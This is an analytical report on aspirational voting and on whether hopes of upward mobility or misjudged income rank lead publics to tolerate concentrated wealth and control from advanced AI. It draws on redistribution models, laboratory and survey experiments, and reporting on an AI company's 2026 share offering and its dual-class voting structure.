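# Aspirational voting and public tolerance for concentrated wealth and control in advanced AI

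## The question and its background

Aspirational voting means voting for the interests of the richer person one expects or hopes to become. Political economists have used the idea to explain why many people oppose redistribution even though they would gain from it. Redistribution here means taxes and transfers that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people after it is earned. Two related explanations are that people may misjudge their chances of getting rich, and that they may accept great fortunes because of the stories they hear about those who got rich.

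The same question applies to advanced AI. A few companies are producing very large fortunes in a short time, and the people who run them also decide how a powerful technology gets built. If the hope of becoming rich makes people tolerate ordinary inequality, it might make them tolerate AI wealth too. But it might not, since most people can picture themselves owning a small business more easily than an AI laboratory.

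### Why a majority should want redistribution

Meltzer and Richard (1981) gave the puzzle its standard form in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*. In their model, the government takes the same share *t* of everyone's earnings and hands the revenue back in equal amounts. A person with income *y*, in a society with mean income *m*, ends up with (1 − *t*)*y* + *tm*, or *y* + *t*(*m* − *y*). Anyone with an income below the mean therefore gains from the tax, as long as everyone's earnings stay the same.

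In a group of five people with incomes of 5, 26, 27, 28 and 64, the mean income is 30 and the median, the middle income, is 27. A 50% tax raises 75, which gives each person 15 when divided equally.

| Income before tax | Income after the 50% tax and the equal payment | Change | Preferred tax rate if taxes reduce earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 | +12.5 | 45% |
| 26 | 28 | +2 | 12% |
| 27 | 28.5 | +1.5 | 9% |
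| 28 | 29 | +1 | 6% |
| 64 | 47 | −17 | 0% |

Four of the five gain. In real income distributions, too, a few high incomes pull the mean above the median, so the poorer side should win under majority rule.

In Meltzer and Richard's model, the four do not take everything because voters know that higher taxes lead people to work less, which leaves less to share. Each voter wants the rate at which *m* + *t*(d*m*/d*t*) = *y*. The left side is what a slightly higher tax would add to everyone's payment, after allowing for the lost earnings, and the right side is what it would cost that voter. The last column of the table shows each voter's preferred rate, assuming that every income shrinks by 1% for each percentage point of tax. Preferred rates fall as income rises, so the person in the middle decides. That person's preferred rate of 9% beats any higher rate with the votes of the people on 27,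 28 and 64, and any lower rate with the votes of the people on 5, 26 and 27.

If the top income doubles to 128 and the others stay the same, the mean rises to 42.8 and the median person's preferred rate triples, from 9% to 27%. The prediction that matters for AI is that the majority will vote for more redistribution when the highest incomes move further ahead of the rest.

Governments have not reliably redistributed more when inequality was higher. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* adapted the model to US states using data from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence that redistribution grew with inequality. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) write that researchers who test the prediction often reject it.

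The majority in this example might be fragile, because three of its four members gain 2 or less from a 50% tax. A modest hope of earning more next year, or a modest doubt that the government will pay the money back, could be enough to turn them against the tax. Meltzer and Richard left out such hopes and doubts. Their voters know all the relevant facts, and their model contains "no capital and no uncertainty", so nobody in it can own a company or hope to earn more.

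### The history of the aspirational voter

The best-known line on the subject is that poor Americans see themselves as "temporarily embarrassed millionaires". People usually credit it to the novelist John Steinbeck, who seems not to have written it. In *A Primer on the Thirties*, Steinbeck (1960) wrote that "Everyone was a temporarily embarrassed capitalist", joking about the self-described Communists he had met in the 1930s, most of them middle-class and middle-aged. In 2004 Ronald Wright, in *A Short History of Progress*, paraphrased Steinbeck as having said that socialism never took root in America because the poor think of themselves as millionaires in temporary difficulty. Later writers quoted Wright's paraphrase as Steinbeck's own words. Because the line began as a joke about middle-class radicals, it is not evidence of how poor Americans see themselves.

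A more careful account came from development economics. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, compare a growing economy to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers who are still stuck cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If only the other lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some cross the line between the lanes. The essay calls the initial good mood the "tunnel effect" and cites a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro as an example. Nearly half of the residents said their own situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and they pointed to jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. This kind of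 tolerance is temporary and depends on seeing people like oneself get ahead, which is hard when the people getting ahead are a few thousand AI engineers.

In 1972 George McGovern, then running for US president, proposed very heavy taxes on large estates, and blue-collar workers protested. The economist Arthur Okun's explanation was that they "apparently wanted some big prizes maintained in the game." *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (Benabou and Ok, 2001) quotes his anecdote at the start of its formal model of upward mobility.

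Australian newspapers took up the phrase "aspirational voter" in the 1990s for people who wanted to get ahead and might leave the Labor Party to do it. In 2008, Samuel Wurzelbacher became an American emblem of such voters. *Joe the Plumber and His Afterlives* (Lehmann, 2023) recounts how he stopped Barack Obama in Toledo, Ohio, to object to a tax increase that would start at $250,000. Wurzelbacher, a plumber's assistant, said he was thinking of buying a business with revenues just above that line. In the presidential debate that followed, "Joe the Plumber" came up 25 times, compared with 16 for "the economy".

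Wurzelbacher can be read as an aspirational voter or, as Lehmann reads him, as someone expressing a cultural grievance in economic terms. Okun's workers may likewise have hoped to leave estates of their own, or they may simply have thought that parents have a right to pass on what they own. Stories like these cannot show which explanation is right, because the same words fit several motives.

### Income, ownership and control

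The arguments about redistribution mostly concern income, the money people receive in a year. AI also raises questions of ownership and control, which are easily confused with income. Ownership means who holds the companies and so has a claim on their future profits. Control means who decides how advanced AI is built and used. In this report, control is concentrated when a few firms, people or officials make those decisions, regardless of who receives the money.

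Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's closing price of $97.17 valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. For comparison, ABC News lists the chipmaker Nvidia at $3.6 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives $1.27 trillion for Anthropic at the same close, presumably from a narrower count of the shares, and puts its employees' stock and options at over $270 billion.

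Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that each of the seven co-founders held shares worth about $20 billion the day after the IPO. Amazon and Google together held $316 billion, more than twice the founders' combined total. Voting power is divided differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock with the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. A separate trust elects most of the board, and as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, the founders' votes count for the other directors and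 for shareholder proposals.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledge is not legally binding. If they keep it, ownership would spread, but control would stay where it is, because the special share does not depend on how much stock they hold. A tax on high incomes would also leave control unchanged, as would a public wealth fund, which holds company shares for the whole population, if its shares carried no votes. If a government bought the AI companies outright, the public would own them, but a few officials could still control them.

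The aspirational explanation is fundamentally about money. Someone who expects to be rich has a selfish reason to oppose taxes on the rich, but that expectation gives them very little reason to accept that seven founders, or a government department, should decide what AI systems may do. Evidence that people tolerate high incomes is therefore weak evidence that they will tolerate concentrated control over AI.

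### How researchers measure tolerance

Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. An interviewer reads out a statement, such as "the government should reduce income differences", and respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree. Such questions are cheap and easy to repeat over decades and across countries. But respondents don't have to give anything up when they answer, and a person can agree that the gap is too wide while opposing every tax that would narrow it.

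Researchers then look for correlations, which measure how closely two answers go together. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 between expecting to rise and opposing redistribution would leave 96% of the variation unexplained. It also would not show what causes what. *Tax politics* (Farrell, 2005) describes a finding by the political scientist Larry Bartels that better-informed voters were much more likely to view George W. Bush's tax cuts negatively. Knowledge may have changed their minds, but people who follow politics closely differ from other people in many ways, any of which could produce the same pattern.

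An information experiment avoids this problem. Researchers give a random half of the respondents facts such as their true place in the income distribution, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the halves were chosen at random, any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the facts. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the belief may not affect the attitude, or respondents may not have believed what they read.

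Studies often report such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of 0.15 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, that shift would move a typical respondent from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move the same respondent to about the 69th. A real effect near 0.1 may still be too small to change the result of a vote unless the vote is close.

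In other experiments, participants make choices with money at stake. In some, they divide earnings between two strangers. They gain nothing themselves, so their choices show what they think is fair when self-interest is removed. In others, researchers create a small artificial society in the laboratory and let participants vote on its taxes. Checchi and Filippin (2003) used this method to test the upward-mobility hypothesis. Each participant faced several versions of the society, which varied in mobility, inequality and how much participants knew about their own income. The results supported the hypothesis, which shows that people can reason this way when an experimenter lays out the odds, but not that they do so in an election.

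Real votes have consequences, which is their great advantage over surveys. But the result of a ballot measure also depends on its wording, the campaign, and who turns out. A defeat can mean that people like the present distribution of wealth, or that they distrusted how the measure was drafted.

In polls and votes, net support is the share in favour minus the share against, in percentage points. A proposal with 45% for and 20% against has net support of +25, and so does one with 60% for and 35% against. Only the second has a majority, and the first has far more undecided people for a campaign to win over. Net support also has a larger margin of error than either share. In a poll of 1,000 people who divide almost evenly, the margin is about 3 points on each share and close to 6 on the difference.

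### Five explanations

In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters consider only the present, know the facts, care only about their own consumption and leisure, and get the tax rate the majority wants. Five views explain why real publics behave differently, and more than one can be true of the same person.

- People with incomes below the mean expect to rise above it, and they vote with that later income in mind.
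- People misjudge where they stand and how likely they are to climb, and so they oppose policies that would in fact benefit them.
- Winner narratives, which are stories, true or invented, that present great success as open to ordinary people or as earned, make large fortunes acceptable even to people who expect none.
- People judge taxes by their sense of fairness and their political ideology, and their own prospects count for little.
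- Most people already object to concentrated wealth, but they do not connect the objection to particular policies, or do not act on it, or act and lose to better-organised interests.

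## The view that people expect to rise

Voters who look ahead may see their interests differently. Someone who earns less than the mean now may expect to earn more than the mean in ten years, when a tax passed now may still be in force. Political economists call this the prospect of upward mobility, or POUM. But most people cannot earn more than the mean in an economy where a few high incomes pull it up, so if a majority expects to, many of them would seem to be wrong.

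Benabou and Ok proved that the view that people expect to rise can hold for voters who know their true chances. It holds only if incomes move in a particular way, and AI may change how they move.

### How a majority can expect to beat the average

Suppose that a person's expected income next period is a function *f* of their income *y* today. Benabou and Ok show that some people below the mean will oppose a tax on next period's income if *f* is rising and concave. This means that people with higher incomes today have better prospects, but each extra unit of income improves those prospects by less, so moving from 10 to 20 helps more than moving from 60 to 70. One reason to expect this shape is that poor families often cannot borrow to invest in a business or in schooling, and the first sums invested tend to bring the highest return.

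In this example, the same five people have incomes of 5, 26, 27, 28 and 64. The function *f*(*y*) = √(30*y*) raises low incomes and lowers high ones, and the group votes today on a 50% tax that starts next period.

| Income today | Change from a 50% tax today | Expected income next period | Change from a 50% tax next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +12.5 | 12.2 | +8.0 |
| 26 | +2 | 27.9 | +0.2 |
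| 27 | +1.5 | 28.5 | −0.1 |
| 28 | +1 | 29.0 | −0.3 |
| 64 | −17 | 43.8 | −7.8 |

Four of the five people gain from taxing today's incomes, but only two gain from taxing next period's. The mean income next period is 28.3, and anyone who earns more than about 26.7 today can expect to exceed it. The people earning 27 and 28 therefore switch from supporting the tax to opposing it, even though they are not overoptimistic about their future incomes.

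The reason is Jensen's inequality. When *f* is concave, the average of everyone's *f*(*y*) is lower than *f* of the average *y*. The richest person loses 20.2 while the other four gain a total of 11.6, so the mean falls below 30. Someone who starts at today's mean of 30 would stay at 30 and so end up above the new mean, as would people who start slightly below 30.

The result does not depend on the fall in the mean. If every income next period were multiplied by 1.06, the mean would return to 30 and the same three people would still lose from the tax, because only income relative to the mean matters. In this model, a voter who expects AI to double their income therefore has no reason to oppose sharing the gains if AI will triple the average income.

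The argument needs three conditions. Expected future income must be concave in present income, meaning that each extra dollar earned now adds less to expected future income than the one before. The tax must last, because voters who can reset it every period will tax the rich while they themselves are poor and stop when they no longer are. Voters must also not mind risk too much, because redistribution insures people against bad luck.

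The second and third conditions are harder to meet than they sound. The person on 27 gains 1.5 from the tax today and loses 0.1 next period, so if the tax started at once, that person would gain overall however long it lasted. Risk also matters, because a forecast of 28.5 may be an even chance of 24.5 or 32.5. Economists measure dislike of risk with a coefficient that is 0 for someone indifferent to it, and Benabou and Ok report that most commonly used values lie between 0.5 and 2. Someone with a coefficient of 1 would value that gamble the same as a certain 28.2, and so would prefer the 28.3 that complete sharing would guarantee.

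### The American numbers

If incomes followed only √(30*y*), they would soon converge and leave nothing to redistribute, but luck keeps them unequal. Benabou and Ok built an example with three income classes and chose the numbers to resemble American family incomes in 1990, when the median was about $35,400 and the mean about $42,700.

| Parents' income | Share of families | Children's chances of a low, middle or high income | Children's expected income |
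|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 33% | 50%, 50%, 0% | $26,000 |
| $36,000 | 44% | 38.5%, 30%, 31.5% | $45,600 |
| $91,000 | 23% | 0%, 60%, 40% | $58,000 |

Mean income is about $41,900 in every generation, and 77% of families always earn less than that. But the middle and top classes, which make up 67% of families, can correctly expect their children's incomes to average more than the mean. These families would therefore vote to abolish redistribution for all future generations. The middle class would vote this way knowing that fewer than one in three of its children will reach the top class.

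That majority is fragile, because the middle class switches to supporting redistribution once its coefficient of risk aversion passes 0.35, which is below the usual range. In a variant that gives middle-class children nearly a 40% chance of reaching the top, 61% oppose redistribution, and that majority holds up to a coefficient of 1.

Benabou and Ok then turned to real families, using published tables of how American households moved between tenths of the income distribution from 1969 to 1976 and from 1979 to 1986. They repeated each seven-year table to look further ahead. These are their results for the later period, using annual incomes:

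| Coefficient of risk aversion | Share better off with full redistribution now | In 7 years | In 14 years | In 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 61% | 51% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 66% | 68% | 73% |

If people don't mind risk, the prospect of rising eliminates the majority for redistribution when they look about twenty years ahead. If they have even a modest dislike of risk, looking further ahead makes redistribution more attractive, since more can go wrong in two decades than in one year. In a 1998 draft, Benabou and Ok reported "significant evidence" of the upward-mobility effect. By 2001 they had added that the demand for insurance probably outweighs it. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that families' odds of moving up or down stay the same for 21 years and depend only on present income. Still, Benabou and Ok, who gave the hypothesis a sound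 basis, doubted that it explains much about American politics.

### Which hopes count

The model's decisive voters are middle-class people who expect to end up moderately above average, not "temporarily embarrassed millionaires". A tiny chance of a vast fortune does not give people the same reason to oppose redistribution. Benabou and Ok consider a lottery in which one winner takes everything. Every ticket has the same expected value, which equals the mean, so nobody expects to lose by sharing the prize, and anyone who dislikes risk would vote to share it. For most of the public, the chance of being one of the few people who get rich from an AI company's shares is close to that kind of lottery.

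The result also depends on the type of tax. Benabou and Ok extended their proof to progressive taxes, whose rates rise with income, and found that *f* must then be concave enough to outweigh the curve of the tax schedule. A tax on very large fortunes has about the most curved schedule possible. In the five-person example, if next period's tax takes 50% of income above 40 and nothing below, only the richest person pays. The other four each gain about 0.4, including the two who rejected the broader tax.

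The model can therefore explain why a middle-class voter opposes a general rise in income tax. Under the model, though, the same voter has almost no reason to protect billionaires, in AI or any other industry, unless the voter greatly overestimates the odds of becoming one.

### Judging one's prospects by other people's

Benabou and Ok assume that voters know the shape of *f*, but real people have to guess it, and one way to do so is to watch what happens to others. Hirschman's tunnel effect is a theory of this kind of guessing, in which drivers stuck in traffic cheer up when the next lane starts to move because they expect theirs to move soon.

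*An Experimental Study of the POUM Hypothesis* (Checchi and Filippin, 2003) summarises a Russian survey from the mid-1990s that fits this account. Ravallion and Lokshin asked whether the government should restrict the incomes of the rich. Support was very high among people who expected their own welfare to fall, whatever their present standard of living. Among people who expected to do better, support was below average, and it dropped sharply as their present standard of living rose.

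The two theories differ most on timing. If incomes stopped moving in the way that favours the middle class, Benabou and Ok's voters would see the change and start supporting redistribution at once. In Hirschman's account, people would keep waiting, perhaps for years, and then turn angry. If he is right, calm during the early years of an AI boom is poor evidence of what people will accept later.

### Laboratory tests

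To test the model, Checchi and Filippin gave each of 95 undergraduates in Milan a low, middle or high starting income. The incomes were 20, 40 and 75 points in one version and 30, 40 and 65 in another, averaging 45 in both. Participants saw their chances of moving between the levels and then chose a tax rate, from 0 to 100%, for their own income over the next one, three or five rounds. The experimenters paid them according to what they had left. There was no vote, and each participant's choice affected only their own income.

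Every participant faced three sets of odds. Only one of them gave a person on the middle income an expected income above the average, at 47 or 48 points. The average tax rates they chose were as follows:

| Odds | Tax lasts 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mobility | 53.7% | 51.3% | 47.6% |
| Higher mobility, but the middle still expects to be below average | 51.2% | 47.5% | 45.3% |
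| The middle expects to rise above average | 47.6% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

After allowing for differences between individuals, Checchi and Filippin found that the prospect of rising above average cut the rate chosen by middle-income participants by about 25 percentage points. It did not change the rate chosen by high-income participants, and higher mobility without that prospect had no clear effect on anyone. These results agree with the model.

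Other results do not fit this view. People on the low income also cut their tax rates, by about 7 percentage points, though they could expect an income of only 31.5 or 36.5 points in the next round and should still have asked for the maximum rate. A purely selfish participant who ignored risk would always have picked 0 or 100%, yet the average choice was 47%. Confusion may explain some of this, since participants got a third of the answers wrong in a quiz on how the tax worked.

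In *The effects of income mobility and tax persistence on income redistribution*, Agranov and Palfrey (2020) added a real vote. They put 430 students at the University of California, Irvine, into groups of five, in which two members could produce twice as much per unit of effort as the other three. Each member proposed a tax rate, the middle proposal took effect, and everyone then decided how much to work. The group shared the tax revenue equally. Each game had two periods, and in some versions the experimenters might reassign the productive roles between periods. Groups played the game ten times, and the last column gives the average for the final five games.

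| Version | Predicted tax rate | Observed tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reshuffle, new vote each period | 47% | 33% |
| 60% chance of a reshuffle, new vote each period | 47% | 30% |
| 60% chance of a reshuffle, one vote binds both periods | 38% | 21% |
| Certain reshuffle, one vote binds both periods | 30% | 16% |

Mobility alone changed little, as the theory predicts. Making the tax last lowered the average tax rate from 30% to 21%, a gap that would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Making the reshuffle certain rather than merely possible lowered the average further, but not by enough to rule out chance. The drop in the median rate was clearer.

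The experiment also relaxes one of Benabou and Ok's conditions. Their voters choose between full sharing and none, so a poor voter opposes sharing only if they expect to pass the mean. Agranov and Palfrey's voters choose a tax rate and know that taxes discourage work, so even a poor voter who expects only to move closer to the mean wants a lower rate. This means *f* can be a straight line. Agranov and Palfrey also measured each student's attitude to risk and, contrary to expectation, found no sign that it affected the votes, though with average earnings of $28 a session, the students had little to insure.

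Their unplanned finding favours Hirschman's view. Low earners who had moved up in earlier games voted for lower taxes than those who had not, though both groups had the same odds in the next game. Konrad and Morath's *Social mobility and redistributive taxation* also found that past changes in income rank, as well as future ones, affected the taxes people chose. Agranov and Palfrey caution that computer programs played two of the three voters in that study's main design, and that the effect was much smaller when all three were human. If experience does affect votes this way, people who have already risen may keep opposing redistribution after their odds have become unfavourable.

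In both the Milan and the Irvine experiments, the richest participants could expect at best to stay where they were, so neither experiment tested what people do when the rich are getting further ahead of everyone else.

### If AI ends mobility

The model gives the opposite result when *f* is convex. If expected income is *y*²/30, people above 30 rise and people below 30 sink. The five incomes become 0.8, 22.5, 24.3, 26.1 and 136.5, and the mean rises to 42.1. Anyone earning less than about 35.5 today then gains from taxing tomorrow's incomes, including some people above today's mean. The person on 27, who lost 0.1 from the 50% tax when *f* was concave, gains 8.9.

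Mobility could also stop, with the rich neither losing ground nor getting further ahead. In Benabou and Ok's three-class example, 33% of families gain from taxing the next generation, but 77% would gain if children inherited their parents' incomes exactly.

Benabou and Ok were not writing about AI, but their model implies that if AI income flows mainly to people who already own capital, well-informed voters should want more redistribution than they would based on today's incomes alone. Voters' expectations about future income would then be a reason to tax the rich rather than protect them.

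In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that the accumulation of capital used to correct itself. Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, buildings and computers. When there were more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lost value and labour gained it, so investment by the rich tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Once robots and computers can do all the work, more capital no longer needs more workers, and the correction stops.

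Income would then depend on ownership, which is far more concentrated than income is today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95, and people would keep their places in the ranking. But the rich usually save more and have access to better investments, such as shares in private companies. If that continues, the gap between them and everyone else will keep growing, as in the *y*²/30 example.

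L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how outsiders succeed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically all the mental work people do. At present, talent is hard to buy because it is rare, hard to recognise and often committed to its own projects. This is how the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, could beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. But anyone with enough money could copy a brilliant AI, and an investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without having to find founders. L Rudolf L imagines children living in their parents' shadow, "with social mobility extinct", even if everyone is comfortable.

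L Rudolf L adds that today's AI tools have made it easier to start a business, because a small team can now do more. So the change may come in two stages. While AI complements ordinary people's work, they may see friends and neighbours get ahead and feel hopeful about their own prospects, as Hirschman's stalled drivers do when the next lane starts to move. If AI later replaces that work, their own progress stops.

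Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, he argues, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or the return on capital must stay high enough to attract new saving forever, however much capital exists. Rapid progress works against this, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors need to recover the loss. Capital's share might rise from 30% to 70% and stop there. This is a good objection to the claim that owners will eventually receive everything, but it offers much less support for the hope of rising. With a capital share of 70%, most income would still depend on what people own, and as Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain.

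Another reply is that new work will appear. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over farm work, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had foreseen. People will also keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people. If so, people could still move up, though perhaps only a few of them, since a few stars tend to earn most of the income from performing.

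Commenters on L Rudolf L's essay object that technology has repeatedly unseated elites who thought their position was permanent, and that big companies with more money and talent still lose to upstarts. The fortunes of Anthropic's seven founders are a recent example of how far people can still rise. But both arguments rely on cases where the upstarts' advantage was human talent, which L Rudolf L expects AI to make cheap.

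Some critics think the worry is misplaced even if mobility does end. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, considers capture by a few oligarchs a narrow possibility between human extinction and plenty for all. Even then, he jokes, ordinary people would each get a moon from some philanthropist's galaxy. *On owning galaxies* questions whether today's property rights would survive such an upheaval. In the model, a person with one moon would still gain from sharing out the galaxies, but people who have everything they need may not care enough to vote for more.

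Trammell and Patel disagree with L Rudolf L about what would happen politically. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They worry mainly that capital would move abroad to escape taxation. L Rudolf L thinks that people whose work nobody needs cannot strike, and that states would have less reason to listen to them. In that case, the majority that would benefit from redistribution would grow but have less power to obtain it.

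## The view that people misjudge their rank and their odds

In Benabou and Ok's model, voters know their true chances of rising. A more common version of the aspirational explanation holds that poorer people oppose redistribution because they think they rank higher than they do, or because they overestimate the odds that they or their children will climb. On this view, they still vote for what they believe is their own interest, as Meltzer and Richard assumed.

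People who hold this view can offer a simple remedy, which is to tell voters the facts. They also make a prediction that economists have tested on tens of thousands of people over the past fifteen years.

People can be wrong about their own rank, a poor child's chance of getting rich, how unequal incomes and wealth are, and who would pay a particular tax. These errors are easy to confuse, but someone who makes one need not make the others, and the effects of correcting them have differed considerably depending on which one was corrected.

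### How one wrong number could defeat a tax

Suppose that the four poorer people in the five-person example know their own incomes of 5, 26, 27 and 28, but think that the richest person earns 40 rather than 64. They would estimate the mean income at 25.2 instead of 30. The people on 26, 27 and 28 would then expect to lose 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 from a 50% tax, so they would vote with the richest person and the tax would fail by four votes to one, even though all three would in fact gain from it.

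If the top income then doubled to 128 and nobody noticed, the person on 27 would gain 7.9 from the tax but would still expect to lose 0.9. On this view, if the public stayed calm during an AI boom, it would be because people didn't know how large the fortunes were and so didn't ask for a share of them.

In this model, a mistake about rank does not by itself lead people to vote against their own interest. Someone who wrongly thinks they are second from the top, but knows the mean income, will still vote in their own interest. Mistakes about rank matter because they usually go with mistakes about what other people earn.

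### Where people think they stand

The best measurements come from *Social Positions and Fairness Views on Inequality* (Hvidberg, Kreiner and Stantcheva, 2022), which linked the survey answers of 9,415 people in Denmark aged 45 to 50 to tax records. Low earners placed themselves too high and high earners too low. People at the 20th percentile of their sector (with higher incomes than only a fifth of the people in it) thought on average that they were above the 40th. People at the 20th percentile of their municipality came closer, guessing about the 30th.

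Surveys can produce this pattern by accident. A person at the very bottom can only err by guessing too high, and a person at the very top by guessing too low, so even random guesses pull the averages towards the middle. Using tax records, Hvidberg and colleagues found that most people knew their own income, with 70% reporting it to within 10%. But low earners underestimated what other people earned, and high earners overestimated it. Those in the top 5% overestimated the income needed to be in that group by about 50%.

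The errors are larger in some other countries. Hoy's blog post *Why are relatively poor people not more supportive of redistribution?* reports that in surveys in India, Nigeria, Mexico, South Africa and Morocco, between 15% and 22% of respondents placed their household in the correct fifth of the income distribution. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

But many people underestimate their rank. Hvidberg and colleagues cite a survey in Buenos Aires in which 55% of households placed themselves too low and 30% too high, and one in Sweden in which 86% of respondents placed themselves too low. If Swedes voted on self-interest alone, telling them their true rank should reduce support for redistribution.

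These measurements are hard to reconcile with the best-known figure on the subject. In 2003 the columnist David Brooks wrote in *The New York Times* that 19% of Americans had told a *Time* magazine poll in 2000 that they were in the top 1% of earners, and that another 20% expected to be there one day. At least 18 of those 19 percentage points must be wrong. Some respondents may have believed they were among the very richest people in the country, but others may have taken "the top 1%" to mean anyone comfortably off. In Denmark, where researchers could check the answers, people near the top tended to place themselves lower. The poll is a reason to doubt that people think easily in percentiles, but it is weak evidence that a fifth of Americans opposed taxes on the rich because they thought they would have to pay them.

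### What people do when they learn their rank

The first experiment favoured the error view. Cruces, Perez Truglia and Tetaz (2011), in *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution*, told some of their respondents in Buenos Aires their household's true income rank. Those who had overestimated their rank then asked for more redistribution. According to Hoy, the whole survey covered 1,054 people, fewer than a third of whom had overestimated their rank.

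Karadja, Mollerstrom and Seim (2017) ran a similar experiment in Sweden, where most people made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rank. People who learned that they ranked higher than they had thought wanted less redistribution. This also fits self-interest, but the whole effect came from people who were already right of centre, and left-leaning Swedes who learned the same thing did not change their views.

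Hoy and Mager (2021) then tested the view in a much larger study and found evidence against it. They surveyed more than 30,000 people in ten countries and told a random half which fifth of the national income distribution they were in. People who learned that they were poorer than they had thought became less concerned about inequality, and no more likely to want the government to reduce it. Among the poorest two-fifths of respondents in Spain, 78.5% of those who received no information said that the income gap was too large, compared with 70.6% of those who learned their rank, according to the American Economic Association's *Against their financial interests* (2021). The fall appeared in seven of the ten countries.

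Hoy and Mager's explanation is that people use their own standard of living as a benchmark. A woman who thinks she is in the middle believes that about half the country lives worse than she does, and she may find that troubling. If she learns that she is in the poorest fifth, she realizes that far fewer people are worse off than she is, and that being poor in her country means living a life she had considered ordinary and bearable. She now has more to gain from redistribution, but she also thinks the poor live better than she had assumed, and these two changes affect her support for redistribution in opposite ways.

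The surveys in the five developing countries also show that a correlation can be misleading here. Hoy found that people who learned they were poorer than they had thought became 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points less likely to call the gap between rich and poor too large. Answers given before the experiment had suggested the opposite effect, because poor people who knew they were poor were 15 to 28 points more likely to prefer low inequality than poor people who thought they were well off.

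Unlike Hoy and Mager, Hvidberg and colleagues found that people in Denmark became more critical of inequality when they learned that they ranked lower than they had thought. The researchers told a random half of their respondents how they ranked among people of their own age, and among those of the same age who shared their gender, municipality, education or sector. On average, this made people rate income differences as more unfair by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and nearly all of the change came from those who had overestimated their rank. The researchers asked about fairness, not taxes, so their results don't show whether these Danes would have voted differently.

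Danish respondents who had been unemployed for at least three months of a year rated inequality as more unfair than similar people who had started from the same rank and kept their jobs. The difference was more than three times as large as the average effect of being told one's rank. Unemployment is not random, so some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. Still, it suggests that falling in rank changes people's views much more than reading about their rank does. If AI puts many people out of work, that experience may affect their views of inequality more than any statistic would.

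### A poor child's chances

Mistakes about mobility are closer to the aspirational idea, since they concern the odds of getting rich. Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Sweden to imagine 100 children from the poorest fifth of families. Respondents then wrote down how many of them would end up in each fifth of the income distribution as adults. Adding up the answers for two of the countries gives this:

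| Out of 100 children from the poorest fifth, how many will ... | US, actual | US, average guess | Sweden, actual | Sweden, average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in the poorest fifth | 33.1 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 32.0 |
| reach the middle fifth or higher | 39.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 44.9 |
| reach one of the top two fifths | 20.5 | 23.7 | 28.4 | 20.4 |
| reach the richest fifth | 7.8 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

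Americans were too optimistic about the chance of climbing to the top. Swedes were too pessimistic about every step, and the other Europeans were mostly too pessimistic as well. Within the United States, people were especially optimistic in states where poor children's actual chances were worse.

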